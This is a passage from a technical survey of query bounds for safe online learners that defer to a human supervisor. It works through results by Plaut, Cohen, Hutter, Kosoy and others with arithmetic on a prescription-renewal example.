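k + (T/k)(d log k + 1/σ) + |A| × (D/ε)^n.

For the prescription learner, the three parts come to about 31,600, 360 and 2,000 queries. More than nine in ten of its queries are therefore random checks, most of which would concern cases the learner considers familiar. Its supervisor would mostly receive routine cases, though they might expect only strange ones.

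The (D/ε)^n term omits a constant factor that depends on the dimension n. The factor comes from the proof, in which Plaut and colleagues enclose the states in a ball and compare volumes. It is about 2 in one dimension and about 1,100 in ten.

### The published rates

Plaut and colleagues set k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) and ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). With smooth inputs, their final bounds are of the following order, where E[D^n] is the expected value of D^n:

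- for the number of queries, T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + E[D^n])
- for regret in the decision process, L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ).

When the learner only has to avoid disaster, the bound on total regret is smaller by a factor of T, so it shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)). For a class with Littlestone dimension d, the same bounds hold without the 1/σ terms, even against an adversary that picks every state exactly.

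The learner can use these settings without knowing σ. The state space can be unbounded, because D is the largest distance between states the learner meets. But D is raised to the nth power, so if D doubles, that factor doubles in one dimension and grows 1,024-fold in ten.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell had proved a weaker query bound for a similar algorithm. In the version published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, the query count is of the order of T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). The table shows query rates for a million decisions, calculated from both bounds rather than measured. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the factors in brackets.

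| Dimension n | Query rate, earlier paper | Query rate, later paper, T^(−1/(2n+2)) | Horizon at which the later rate reaches 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 25% | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 72% | 53% | 10^44 |

The theorems guarantee that both rates go to zero as the horizon grows, but in ten dimensions the later one takes 10^44 decisions to fall to 1%. This is due to the *curse of dimensionality*, which means that the number of points needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when the dimension n is large.

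The bounds are even weaker when some of what the table leaves out is restored. With D, L, d, σ and the unstated constants set to 1 and the logarithm kept, the bound on average regret is 36% in one dimension, 125% in two and over 700% in ten. Since average regret can't exceed 100%, a million decisions are too few for the published settings to guarantee anything about regret in two dimensions. In ten dimensions with two actions, the query bound is vacuous too, because the random checks (about 534,000) and the geometric part (about 570,000) together exceed the number of decisions.

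The later analysis improves on the earlier one by making better use of the random checks. Its bound on wrong proposals is proportional to T/k instead of (T/k)². For a learner that checks one decision in 32, that means a factor of 32 instead of about 1,000. The table alone does not show this improvement, because the earlier paper also has a slightly better regret bound, T^(−1/(2n+1)) instead of T^(−1/(2n+2)).

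### What lower regret costs in queries

The published settings fix one balance between regret and queries, but the general bounds allow others. The short calculation below gives the number of queries for any regret target. It is arithmetic on the upper bounds of Plaut and colleagues, not a theorem they proved, and it omits logarithms, constants, the number of actions and the 1/σ term.

Let ρ be the average regret per step that the supervisor will accept in the decision process. For long runs, ρ is about equal to R, the added risk of disaster over the whole run.

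1. The number of wrong proposals is about Td/k, and each costs at most Lε, so ρ = LεTd/k.
2. The threshold that just meets the target is therefore ε = ρk/(LTd).
3. With that threshold, the geometric part of the query count, (D/ε)^n, becomes (DLTd/(ρk))^n.
4. More random checks raise k and lower the geometric part. The two are equal when k = (DLTd/ρ)^(n/(n+1)).

The query count is then of the order of

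(D L T d / ρ)^(n/(n+1)).

We can check this with one dimension, a million decisions, a regret target of 0.1, and D, L and d equal to 1. The formula gives k ≈ 3,162. The learner makes about 1,000,000/3,162 ≈ 316 wrong proposals, and the threshold is 0.1 × 3,162/1,000,000 ≈ 0.000316. Their product is a regret of 0.1, which meets the target. Covering a line of length 1 at that threshold takes about 3,162 queries, which equals k.

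| Dimension n | Queries for ρ = 0.1 | Queries for ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 3,200 | 10,000 |
| 2 | about 46,000 | about 215,000 |
| 10 | 2.3 million (vacuous) | 19 million (vacuous) |

These figures are for T = 1,000,000, again with D, L and d equal to 1. An entry is vacuous when it exceeds the number of decisions, because a learner that asks every time has no regret. In ten dimensions, this proof gives no better bound than asking every time, though a learner may not need to ask that often. The other entries are optimistic. Restoring the logarithm, the 1/σ term and both actions raises the first of them from about 3,200 to about 30,000.

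Under the formula, cutting the acceptable regret to a tenth multiplies the number of queries by about 3 in one dimension and about 8 in ten. Doubling the horizon multiplies it by 1.4 and 1.9 respectively, so in ten dimensions a longer deployment hardly lowers the query rate. The number of queries stays below T only if T exceeds (DLd/ρ)^n. With ρ = 0.1, that means more than 10 decisions in one dimension, 100 in two and ten billion in ten.

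For a fixed target, queries grow as T^(n/(n+1)), or the square root of T in one dimension. The published exponent of 3/4 is higher partly because the published settings reduce regret as T grows, and partly because they don't balance the two parts of the query count. At the same regret, balanced settings would need only T^(5/8) queries in one dimension, or about 5,600 instead of 31,600 for a million decisions. In ten dimensions, they would need only about 6% fewer queries. Plaut and colleagues say that they accepted slightly looser bounds for readability. Their settings also require only T and n, whereas the balanced ones require knowing D, L and d beforehand. At the earlier paper's level of regret, the later bounds allow T^(2/3) queries in one dimension instead of T^(5/6), or 10,000 instead of 100,000 for a million decisions.

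### Ways around the dimension

Plaut and colleagues expect prior recorded data to reduce the number of queries, and the arithmetic above supports this. If past renewals and refusals already cover the line at a spacing of 0.0001, the geometric part disappears, and the random checks fall from about 3,200 to 1,000 for a regret of 0.1 over a million decisions. In ten dimensions, however, someone would have to collect on the order of 10^10 records to cover the space even at a spacing of 0.1.

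The bound may be lower if the states occupy only a small part of the space, because the packing argument counts only states that the learner meets. If ten laboratory values are so closely related that patients vary in only two independent ways, the geometric part grows roughly as (D/ε)² rather than (D/ε)¹⁰. The relevant n is then the number of independent ways in which cases vary, which may be far smaller than the number of measurements. It would have to be very small for the bound to be useful, because at a regret of 0.01 the formula is already vacuous for a million decisions in three dimensions.

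Liaw and Plaut remove the supervisor because it may be impractical to provide a person for every deployed system. Their learner makes no queries and does nothing when an input is too far from familiar inputs. Its regret bound still depends exponentially on the dimension, and they describe the bound as most meaningful when there are few dimensions.

Knowing more about the shape of the trusted policy can reduce the number of queries much further. Réveillard, Saketos and colleagues (2025), in *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, study a system that answers users' questions and can pass any of them to a human expert. A language model turns each question into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar questions near each other. They assume that questions with the same answer fill a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

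The learner can then deduce some answers with certainty. If the doctor has renewed at scores of 0.6 and 0.9, and the scores that lead to renewal form a convex region, the doctor would also renew at 0.7. The learner acts alone inside the *convex hull* of the recorded points for each answer (the smallest convex region that contains them), where it is never wrong, and asks everywhere else. Réveillard and colleagues prove that when cases lie on a line and are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the learner needs at most 2N log(T + 1) queries on average for N possible answers and T decisions. With two answers and a million decisions, that is about 55 queries. They also prove that for any algorithm, the total number of queries and errors grows at least logarithmically with T in the worst case.

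The difference between 55 and several thousand comes from the assumptions. The convex-hull learner needs cases that arrive independently. Réveillard and colleagues point out that an adversary could otherwise keep presenting cases in the shrinking gap between the two regions, forcing the learner to ask nearly every time or keep making mistakes. Their model penalizes a wrong answer equally however close the case is to the boundary. Under local generalization the same adversary is much less dangerous, because its cases get ever closer to recorded ones, where a mistake does little harm.

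Convexity does not remove the curse of dimensionality either. In d dimensions, the bound grows as the dth power of log T. A convex hull of random points also fills almost none of the space until the number of points is exponential in d, so convexity starts to save queries only then. The embeddings that Réveillard and colleagues tested have between 784 and 4,096 dimensions, and even for d = 784, e^d is about 10^340.

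In their experiments, Réveillard and colleagues let the learner guess outside the hulls when one hull is sufficiently closer than the next. They tested it on Quora questions sorted into 1,103 groups that each share an answer. A correct answer without help earned 1 point, a call to the expert lost 1 and a wrong answer lost 10. The guessing learner had the lowest regret of the four methods, and it did best with settings that let it guess freely. It also did better with the 4,096-dimensional embedding than with the smaller ones, which suggests that the nominal dimension is a poor guide to difficulty, although that embedding also came from a much larger language model. The researchers chose the best setting for each method after seeing the results, and they have no regret bound for the guessing version. Its success also depends on the penalty for errors being small, and here a wrong answer lost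 only as many points as ten calls to the expert.

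## Query bounds for learners that weigh a list of hypotheses

A learner can keep a list of hypotheses about the trusted policy, give each one a weight, and ask for help when hypotheses that still look credible disagree about the current case. This method does not require measuring distances or assuming convex regions. The query bounds for such learners depend on how much weight the true hypothesis had at the start, which is usually less when the list is longer. The bounds contain no term for the dimension of the state space.

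Suppose the prescription learner lists 1,000 evenly spaced cut-offs, one of which is the doctor's. It acts alone when all the remaining candidates agree and asks when they don't. Every answer rules out at least one candidate, so the learner asks at most 999 times, however long it runs, and it never makes a mistake. Ten queries are enough if each score falls in the middle of the range still in doubt. If scores arrive uniformly at random and the true cut-off is in the middle of the list, the average is about 14. An adversary can force all 999 by choosing scores that separate one candidate at a time from the rest.

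This is consistent with the proof that too few queries can make failure nearly certain. The 10,000 independent sections in that example allow 2^10,000 possible trusted policies, and the number grows with the horizon. A learner with a fixed, finite list assumes that the number of possible policies does not grow.

### Trusted policies that vary their answers

Eliminating hypotheses works only if the trusted policy always gives the same answer in the same situation. If the doctor sometimes renews and sometimes withholds for similar patients, an unlikely answer makes a hypothesis less credible without disproving it. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) presents a learner for this case. Each hypothesis gives a probability for every action, which may depend on everything that has happened so far. The list of hypotheses can be infinite, as long as they can be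 numbered, and the environment never resets.

1. Each hypothesis starts with a *prior weight*, and the weights add up to 1. After each answer, the learner multiplies every weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to that answer, then rescales. The result is the *posterior*. Weights don't change when the learner acts alone.
2. The learner ranks the hypotheses by weight. It keeps a hypothesis in its *top set* if the weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it.
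3. For each action, it finds the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the top set assigns. It takes the action unaided with that probability.
4. These minimums usually add up to less than 1. With the leftover probability the learner asks, and the trusted policy chooses the action.

Suppose four hypotheses have weights of 90%, 9%, 0.9% and 0.1%, and α is 0.01. The top set contains the first two, and lowering α to 0.005 would add the third. If one of the first two gives renewal a probability of 90% and the other gives it 70%, the learner uses the lower probability for each action. It therefore renews unaided with a probability of 70%, withholds unaided with a probability of 10%, and asks with the remaining 20%. If the two hypotheses agreed exactly, the minimums would add up to 1 and the learner would never ask. If one always renewed and the other always withheld, both minimums would be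 zero and it would always ask.

Under the minimum rule, the learner cannot take any action unaided more often than the trusted policy would, as long as the true hypothesis is in the top set. Under the same condition, it never takes an action unaided that the trusted policy would never take.

Actions that the trusted policy rarely takes are harder to control than actions it never takes. Suppose the doctor really does renew 90% of the time. The learner withholds unaided in 10% of cases and asks in another 20%, and the doctor withholds in a tenth of those, so treatment is withheld in 12% of cases instead of 10%. In general, a query probability of θ can make an action up to 1 + θ times as likely as under the trusted policy, and over a long run these factors multiply. Cohen and colleagues use these factors to limit the probability of any bad event, provided that the world responds in the same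 way whoever acts. By their inequalities, however, the limit is informative only for events whose probability under the trusted policy is below e^(−Q), where Q is the bound on the expected number of queries, so the guarantee protects mainly against things the trusted policy would never do. If Q were only 100, the event's probability under the trusted policy would have to be below about 4 in 10^44.

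### From cubed probabilities to a number of queries

Write θ_t for the query probability at step t, |A| for the number of actions and w for the prior weight of the true hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected value of (θ₁³ + θ₂³ + θ₃³ + …) ≤ |A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

The sum covers an endless deployment, so a finite bound means that queries must become rarer. The proof first bounds the total squared disagreement among credible hypotheses over the answers that the learner sees. The learner sees an answer at step t only with probability θ_t, and this third factor turns the square into a cube.

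A supervisor needs the sum of the probabilities themselves, because that is the expected number of queries. Hölder's inequality gives it:

θ₁ + … + θ_T ≤ T^(2/3) × (θ₁³ + … + θ_T³)^(1/3).

For a given sum of cubes, the plain sum is largest when all the probabilities are equal. If the cubes add up to 1 over 1,000 steps, for example, the worst case is a probability of 0.1 at every step, which makes 100 queries, or 1,000^(2/3). Taking expectations and inserting the theorem gives

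expected queries by step T ≤ T^(2/3) × (|A| × (24/w + 12))^(1/3) / α.

The exponent is 2/3 in any dimension, whereas the distance-based bound has an exponent of 3/4 in one dimension and 21/22 in ten. However, the other factors make the bound large when w is small. A second theorem by Cohen and colleagues shows that the probability of the true hypothesis ever dropping out of the top set is at most α/w. Keeping that risk to 1% therefore requires α = w/100, and the bound on queries then grows roughly as w^(−4/3). With ten times as many equally weighted hypotheses, the bound allows about 20 times as many queries.

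The table shows how long a deployment must be before the bound falls below one query per decision. The figures come from the theorems, assuming two actions, equal prior weights and a 1% risk of discarding the true hypothesis. The last column gives the limit for a learner that eliminates hypotheses, which applies only if the trusted policy always answers the same query the same way.

| Hypotheses | Horizon at which the bound becomes informative | Most queries if answers never vary |
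|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 10^9 | 1 |
| 10 | about 5 × 10^11 | 9 |
| 1,000 | about 5 × 10^19 | 999 |
| 1,000,000 | about 5 × 10^31 | 999,999 |

Even with two hypotheses, the bound guarantees fewer queries than decisions only over horizons far longer than a million decisions. Its exponent of 2/3 still looks right for this query rule. Suppose one hypothesis renews 50% of the time and the other 51.4%. The learner asks in only 1.4% of cases, and each answer barely favours one hypothesis over the other. At α = 0.005, a rough calculation suggests that telling them apart takes most of a million decisions and on the order of 10,000 queries, which is T^(2/3) for T = 1,000,000. Over a longer horizon, a smaller difference between the hypotheses again leads to about T^(2/3) queries. These queries improve the learner's decisions very little, because the two policies are nearly the same.

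The learner in the distance-based proofs also weighs a list of hypotheses, but its mistake bound grows only with the logarithm of the list's length. Its distance rule lets it tolerate some wrong proposals, whereas the learner here asks for help if even one credible hypothesis disagrees. Cohen and colleagues compare their bound to those for predictors that trust the single most probable hypothesis, whose errors can grow as 1/w, rather than to those for full Bayesian averaging, whose errors grow as log(1/w). They call the cubic dependence on α "unfortunate" and are unsure whether a better proof could remove it.

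### Half a million hypotheses at a travel agency

Cohen and colleagues also ran the learner in a simulated travel agency, where the trusted policy is an employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. Each recommendation specifies four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the employee chooses "yes" with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1. That makes 12 unknown probabilities with three possible values each, or 3^12 = 531,441 hypotheses.

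A client quits once the recommendations make some other set of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the client's true preferences. Someone who always wants a Michelin star therefore leaves after one recommendation of a restaurant without one.

In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the learner asked the employee an average of 487 times per run, or in 1.5% of steps, with a reported spread of 53. No client ever quit. A client wants a recommendation in only three of every eight steps, and under every hypothesis there is nothing to do in the others. The learner therefore passed about 4% of the roughly 12,300 real decisions in each run to the employee.

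For the same case, the bound allows about 6 × 10^19 queries, which is 10^17 times the measured number. There are 17 actions (16 combinations of features and doing nothing), α is 10^(−14), and w is 1/531,441 if all the hypotheses start out equal. The limit on the sum of cubes is then about 2 × 10^50, although the sum cannot exceed 32,768 over 32,768 steps. The bound multiplies the cube root of that limit, about 6 × 10^16, by T^(2/3), which is 1,024. The tiny α only partly explains the bound's size. It keeps the risk of losing the true hypothesis to about 5 in a billion, but at a risk of 1% the bound would still allow 3 × 10^13 queries.

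A short calculation comes much closer to the measurement. To leave the top set, a wrong hypothesis must fall to about 10^(−14) of the true one's weight. When the choice is between probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3, each answer doubles or halves the odds, and it takes three answers on average to gain one net doubling in favour of the true hypothesis. 10^14 is about 2^46.5, so this takes about 140 answers per client, or 420 for all three. The slowest of a client's four features determines when the queries stop, which would explain much of the remaining difference.

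In this simulation, making α ten times smaller should add about ten queries per client, whereas the bound grows tenfold. The number of queries should also level off instead of growing with the horizon, because the possible probabilities are far apart. The list is unusually convenient for the learner, because each answer gives evidence on four features at once. It also contains the true policy by construction, so the experiment cannot show what happens when that policy is missing.

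### An advisor the learner can outperform

Cohen and colleagues' learner tries to behave like the trusted policy. Kosoy's learner uses the trusted policy, or advisor, to find out which actions are safe, and works out for itself which safe action is best. Each of Kosoy's N hypotheses describes both how the world responds to actions and how the advisor behaves. The advisor must be what Kosoy calls *sane*, meaning that it avoids traps and takes a best action with a probability above some fixed q.

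The learner divides time into intervals. At the start of each one, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether every remaining hypothesis gives the advisor some chance of taking the same action. If so, the action is safe, because a sane advisor never enters a trap. If not, the learner delegates. It also discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold, η, since otherwise even very unlikely hypotheses could force it to keep delegating.

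The number of delegations is limited because each one is informative. The learner delegates only when hypotheses with a combined weight of at least η disagree with the others about what the advisor might do. Watching the advisor then provides, on average, at least about η × q units of information. With N equally likely hypotheses, the learner can gain only ln N units in total, so the expected number of delegations is on the order of ln N/(ηq). For ten hypotheses, η = 0.01 and q = 0.1, this is about 2,300.

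A higher threshold would reduce the number of delegations, but it also raises the risk of discarding the truth, which can be as high as η(N − 1), or 9% in this example. Kosoy therefore lowers η as the learner's planning horizon grows. That horizon depends on the *discount factor*, γ, by which the value of a reward shrinks with each step of delay. Rewards more than about 1/(1 − γ) steps away hardly count, so γ = 0.999999 corresponds to a horizon of about a million steps. Kosoy's bounds are of the following order:

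- for regret as a share of the total reward available, N^(3/2) × (1 − γ)^(1/4)
- for the number of delegations, N^(3/2) × (1 − γ)^(−1/4).

These leave out logarithms and factors for q, the number of actions and the loss from recoverable errors. At a horizon of a million steps, the powers of 1 − γ alone give 3% regret and 32 delegations, far below the 10,000 or so delegations that T^(2/3) would give. When the other factors are included, with ten hypotheses, two actions, q = 0.1 and the unstated constants set to 1, the regret bound falls to 10% only at a horizon of about 3 × 10^11 steps. At that horizon, the theorem gives at most a 20% chance of more than 2.8 million delegations, or about one in every 100,000 steps.

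The bound on delegations holds with high probability but does not limit the expected number. For any number of delegations, however large, the theorem allows a small chance that the learner will exceed it, and this chance shrinks only as the horizon grows. This is the chance that the learner has discarded the true hypothesis, after which the proof does not constrain its behavior.

Always delegating would be safe in Kosoy's model, but it could be a poor strategy. For example, a doctor who never prescribes a dangerous dose but picks at random among the safe ones is sane, yet a learner that always asked this doctor would do no better than picking a safe dose at random. Kosoy's learner uses the doctor only to find out which doses are safe, observes how patients respond, and settles on the best dose. The learner that Plaut and colleagues study could not do this, because it never observes rewards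 and can only try to match its trusted policy.

### Queries that die out at an unknown rate

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) drops the restriction to finitely many states and hypotheses. Its learner keeps one list of hypotheses about the world and another about its mentor, the trusted policy. It selects world hypotheses from the most probable down until they hold a share β of the total weight, such as 95%, then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward across the selected hypotheses.

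A learner this pessimistic would never try anything new by itself, so it relies on the mentor to explore. At each step it draws one hypothesis from each list and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It asks for help if that estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the learner eventually does at least as well as its mentor and that its query probability goes to zero. They give no rate and write that they would have preferred finite bounds. Without a rate, the result is of little use for planning. For example, a query probability of 1/ln t at step t goes to zero, but it is still 7% after a million steps and 3.6% after a trillion.

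The safety guarantee comes from the learner's pessimism. For any event that has never happened, the learner's list may include a copy of the true world in which all reward stops once the event occurs. While that copy remains under consideration, causing the event has a worst-case value of zero, so the learner does something else or asks for help. The probability that the learner is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β) divided by the copy's prior weight. If that weight is one in a million, a 1% bound on the risk requires β = 0.99999999. The main attraction of the approach is that nobody has to describe the event in advance.

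The learner can also behave quite differently from its mentor. In an example from Cohen and Hutter, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which earns a reward of 1, and tails, which earns 1/2. However pessimistic the learner is, in the long run it chooses heads more than half the time. Cohen and Hutter had wondered whether enough pessimism would make the learner indistinguishable from the mentor, and this example shows that it does not. The difference is welcome when the mentor is merely inefficient, but less so if the mentor has reasons that the reward does not capture.

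### Counting states instead of hypotheses

If the number of states is finite, a learner needs neither a distance nor a short list of hypotheses, because it can eventually ask about every state. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that if the expert is perfectly rational, seeing each state once is enough to determine the optimal policy, so the learner needs at most one query per state. If the expert sometimes errs, seeing each state once is not enough.

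*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of query. The learner specifies a policy and asks for a *rollout*, a record of what happens when someone or something else carries it out. In a large class of processes with irreversible errors, the algorithm's regret over a horizon of T steps grows as √T, while it requests only on the order of log T steps of rollout. For a horizon of a million steps, log T is about 14. But a rollout is harder to provide than an answer to "what would you do here?", and without a good simulator, somebody has to carry out a policy that may be dangerous.

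Plaut and colleagues say that the regret bounds in their paper and in Kosoy's both grow linearly with the number of states. But Kosoy states the theorem in terms of the number of hypotheses and leaves a version in terms of states to future work.

Zhang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Learn*, prove that some dependence on the number of states is unavoidable in a related problem. Their learner has some historical records and can query a simulator. It picks a state and a time, a collaborator with a fixed policy picks the action, and the simulator returns the reward and the next state. With no historical records, the number of queries needed in the worst case is at least of the order of

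H³ × |S| / (p × shortfall²),

where H is the number of decisions in an episode, |S| the number of states, p the smallest probability with which the collaborator takes any action, and the shortfall is how far below the optimum the final policy may be. For 10 decisions, 100 states, p = 0.1 and a shortfall of 0.1, this is about 100 million. It is far lower when the best policy is clearly better than the rest.

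These queries go to a simulator before deployment, so they use computing time, not a supervisor's attention. One of the paper's experiments still shows that a short list can require many queries if its policies are hard to tell apart. Zhang and colleagues used laboratory data on how cancer cell lines respond to drugs. The learner had to choose between two drugs for each of six cancer types, which makes only 64 possible policies. It needed about 6,000 queries to certify a nearly optimal one, and about three times as many when it spread its queries evenly. Most of the queries went to cancers for which the two drugs worked about equally well, such as colorectal cancer, where 7 of 14 cell lines responded to one drug and 8 of 14 to the other.

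The number of states also grows exponentially with the number of measurements, so counting states does not remove the curse of dimensionality. Lists of hypotheses have a similar problem, because a list must be longer when the learner assumes less about how the trusted policy treats different states.

### When the truth is not on the list

All these guarantees assume realizability. Cohen and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic in many settings, because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They suggest that if the closest hypothesis on the list rarely causes a bad event, the learner will probably rarely cause it either, but they do not prove this.

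The earlier case of an interacting drug missing from the record shows one way it could fail. Suppose the doctor withholds the prescription from the 2% of patients who take the interacting drug, and no hypothesis on the learner's list refers to that drug. If the hypotheses allow for random variation, the best match is a doctor who withholds the prescription from 2% of patients at random. As answers accumulate, the learner becomes confident in this hypothesis and stops asking. It then renews the prescription for 98 of every 100 patients who take the interacting drug. If the hypotheses allowed no variation, a single unexpected answer could rule out the whole list, which would at least reveal the problem.

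The learner would not discover the mistake later, because it updates its weights only when it asks, and it never asks again once the credible hypotheses agree everywhere. The random checks in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm would keep producing evidence that the list is wrong, although the algorithm's guarantee does not cover a wrong list.

A longer list is more likely to include the truth, but it also reduces the weight of each hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues mention a list of all computer programs that run in linear time, with each program's weight halving for every extra bit of length. This list would cover a great many policies, but a policy that takes 1,000 bits to write down would start with a weight of about 10^(−301), and the query bound would contain a factor above 10^400.

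Cohen and colleagues argue informally that initial training can help. The learner asks at every step for a while, then uses its posterior as the new prior. If each answer contradicts hypotheses holding half the weight, about 20 answers are enough to raise the true hypothesis's weight from one in a million to a substantial share. In the worst case, each answer rules out only one hypothesis, and the initial training helps very little.

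Choosing α is also difficult. Cohen and colleagues recommend setting it a few orders of magnitude below the prior weight of the true hypothesis, but the designers don't know which hypothesis is true, so they have to guess that weight. If they set α too high, the learner may drop the true hypothesis from its top set and act on wrong ones, while setting it too low makes the learner ask more often than it needs to. A very small α adds few questions when hypotheses are as easy to tell apart as in the travel agency, but it could keep a supervisor answering questions for a long time when many are nearly identical.

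Finally, the learner has to compute the weights. The travel agency's half a million hypotheses are manageable because the 12 features are independent, so the program needs to track only 36 numbers. Few real policies can be split into independent features this way. Kosoy's algorithm goes through every remaining hypothesis at every step. Cohen and Hutter say that their learner is tractable only when its hypotheses are very simple, and offer it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. An approximation may leave out the hypothesis whose disagreement would have prompted a query, and none of these theorems limits how often that happens.

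## Query bounds from the expert's margin and the policy class

A learner does not always need to query a state it has not seen before. Suppose the prescription learner knows that the doctor renews above a single cut-off on the kidney-function score, and has seen the doctor renew at 0.6. Every cut-off that fits this answer also implies renewal at 0.97, even if no earlier patient scored above 0.7. The distance rule would make the learner ask about a new patient who scored 0.97, but the answer could not rule out any of the remaining cut-offs. If the learner skips such queries, the number it still makes depends on how the policies in the class differ from one another. Even an infinite class can need few queries if each answer determines the doctor's action in many states.

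### Asking at random

The simplest way to save queries takes no account of this. In *label-efficient prediction*, the learner acts first and then tosses a biased coin to decide whether to find out what the right action was. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label-efficient prediction*, proved matching upper and lower bounds on regret for a fixed number of queries. With N candidate policies, T decisions and k queries on average, the regret against the best candidate is at most

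T × √(2 ln N / k),

according to *Prediction Learning and Games*, a 2006 textbook by Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi. For 1,000 cut-offs, a million decisions and 10,000 queries, that is about 37,000, or 3.7% of the decisions. The textbook also proves that with only two candidates, any learner can face a sequence of cases on which its regret is at least 0.14 × T/√k, or 1,400 in this example.

The average regret per decision depends on the number of queries but not on the horizon. It goes to zero if queries grow slightly faster than log T × log log T. With logarithms to base 2, that product is only about 86 for a million decisions, but with 86 queries the bound on average regret is still 40%. The bound is better when one candidate is always right, since regret is then of the order of T ln(NT)/k, or about 2,000 with 10,000 queries. (The random checks in Plaut and colleagues' algorithm do the same job.)

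A learner that queries with a fixed probability also wastes queries once one candidate is clearly ahead. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven) describes a learner that chooses more carefully when to ask, while keeping regret optimal in the worst case. If one candidate beats the others by a fixed gap, this learner needs roughly √T/gap² queries over T decisions, or about 4,000 queries in a million decisions for a gap of 0.5.

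All these answers arrive after the learner has acted, so they cannot prevent an irreversible error. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) gives the learner the answer before it acts. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces regret from T/√k to T²/k² once k exceeds T^(2/3). With k = 100,000 queries in T = 1,000,000 decisions, regret falls from about 3,200 to 100. But the learner still asks at random times, so it can make a fatal decision between two queries.

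### Asking only when candidates disagree

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets a stricter standard. At every step the learner must either give an answer accurate to within a set tolerance or say "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure, and the probability of failure must stay below some δ. The goal is to limit the number of times the learner says "I don't know", even if an adversary chooses the cases.

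The learner that eliminates cut-offs one by one meets this standard, with a limit of |H| − 1 for |H| hypotheses.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar owner who wants to predict fights. One regular, the instigator, starts a fight every night they come, unless another regular, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner doesn't know who either one is. Suppose there are three regulars, Ann, Bob and Cal, which makes six possible pairs of instigator and peacemaker. On the first night only Ann and Bob come. The six hypotheses disagree about whether there will be a fight, so the owner says "I don't know." A fight breaks out, which means Cal must be the peacemaker. The owner can now predict a quiet night for any group that includes Cal, even though Cal has never been in the bar. The owner still can't predict a night with Ann alone or Bob alone, but one more "I don't know" settles both. With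 30 regulars there are over a billion possible groups but only 870 hypotheses, so the owner needs at most 869 answers.

An infinite policy class can also have a low query bound. If the right answer is a weighted sum of d measurements with unknown weights, and there is no noise, d answers are enough. In Li and colleagues' route-planning example, a traveller who has paid 3 for a road with features (1, 1, 1) and 1 for a road with features (1, 0, 0) can work out that a road with features (0, 1, 1) costs 2. A traveller who instead guesses weights that fit the first trip keeps taking the same route and never finds out that another is cheaper.

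This standard suits settings where errors are irreversible, because the learner never acts on a guess. Li and colleagues developed it for exploration algorithms, in which "I don't know" prompts the learner to try the unknown option itself. If that option could be fatal, the learner should query instead.

A learner that never guesses can need a very large number of queries. Suppose a doctor renews only if certain items on a 40-item checklist all hold, and the learner doesn't know which items matter. A learner that withholds renewal whenever it is unsure makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that may not make any mistakes can need on the order of 2^20 (about a million) answers.

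Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum studied what lies between these extremes in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*. A learner that may make j mistakes needs to say "I don't know" at most (j + 1) × |H|^(1/(j+1)) times. For 1,000 hypotheses and two permitted mistakes, that is 30 times, compared with 999 when no mistakes are permitted. A refined version of the method needs about 45 for one permitted mistake. With ten permitted mistakes, the learner never has to say "I don't know".

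A learner allowed one mistake follows the majority of the surviving hypotheses when fewer than √|H| of them disagree (about 32 if |H| is 1,000). If the majority is wrong, at most 31 hypotheses are left, and the learner can eliminate those without guessing again. If the minority is larger, the learner says "I don't know", and the answer removes at least 32 hypotheses. In this model the learner sees the right answer after every step, including the steps on which it guesses, so the supervisor may have to label everything. Fewer queries are no help if the one mistake is fatal, so the method makes sense only with something like the distance rule.

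### When the expert's answers vary

Most people sometimes answer the same question differently, and this noise sharply raises the number of queries. By Li and colleagues' bound, estimating how often a doctor renews for one particular kind of patient takes 185 answers if the estimate must be within 0.1 of the truth with 95% confidence, and more than 18,000 if it must be within 0.01. But the learner usually needs to find out only which action the doctor prefers, which takes fewer answers when the preference is strong.

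*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) gives bounds that depend on how strongly the expert prefers one action over the others. The *margin* in a state is the probability of the expert's most likely action minus that of the next most likely. A doctor who renews for 90% of similar patients has a margin of 0.8, and one who renews for 55% has a margin of 0.1. The learner has a class of models, each giving the expert's probabilities in every state, and assumes that one of them is correct. At each step, it does the following:

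1. It estimates the expert's probabilities and takes the action with the highest one.
2. It looks at every model that roughly agrees with its own past estimates in the states where it asked, and finds how far such a model can differ from the current estimate in the present state. Call this difference Δ.
3. It asks if the margin of its own estimate is at most 2γΔ, where γ is a constant that depends on how the models turn scores into probabilities.
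4. It updates its estimates only if it asked.

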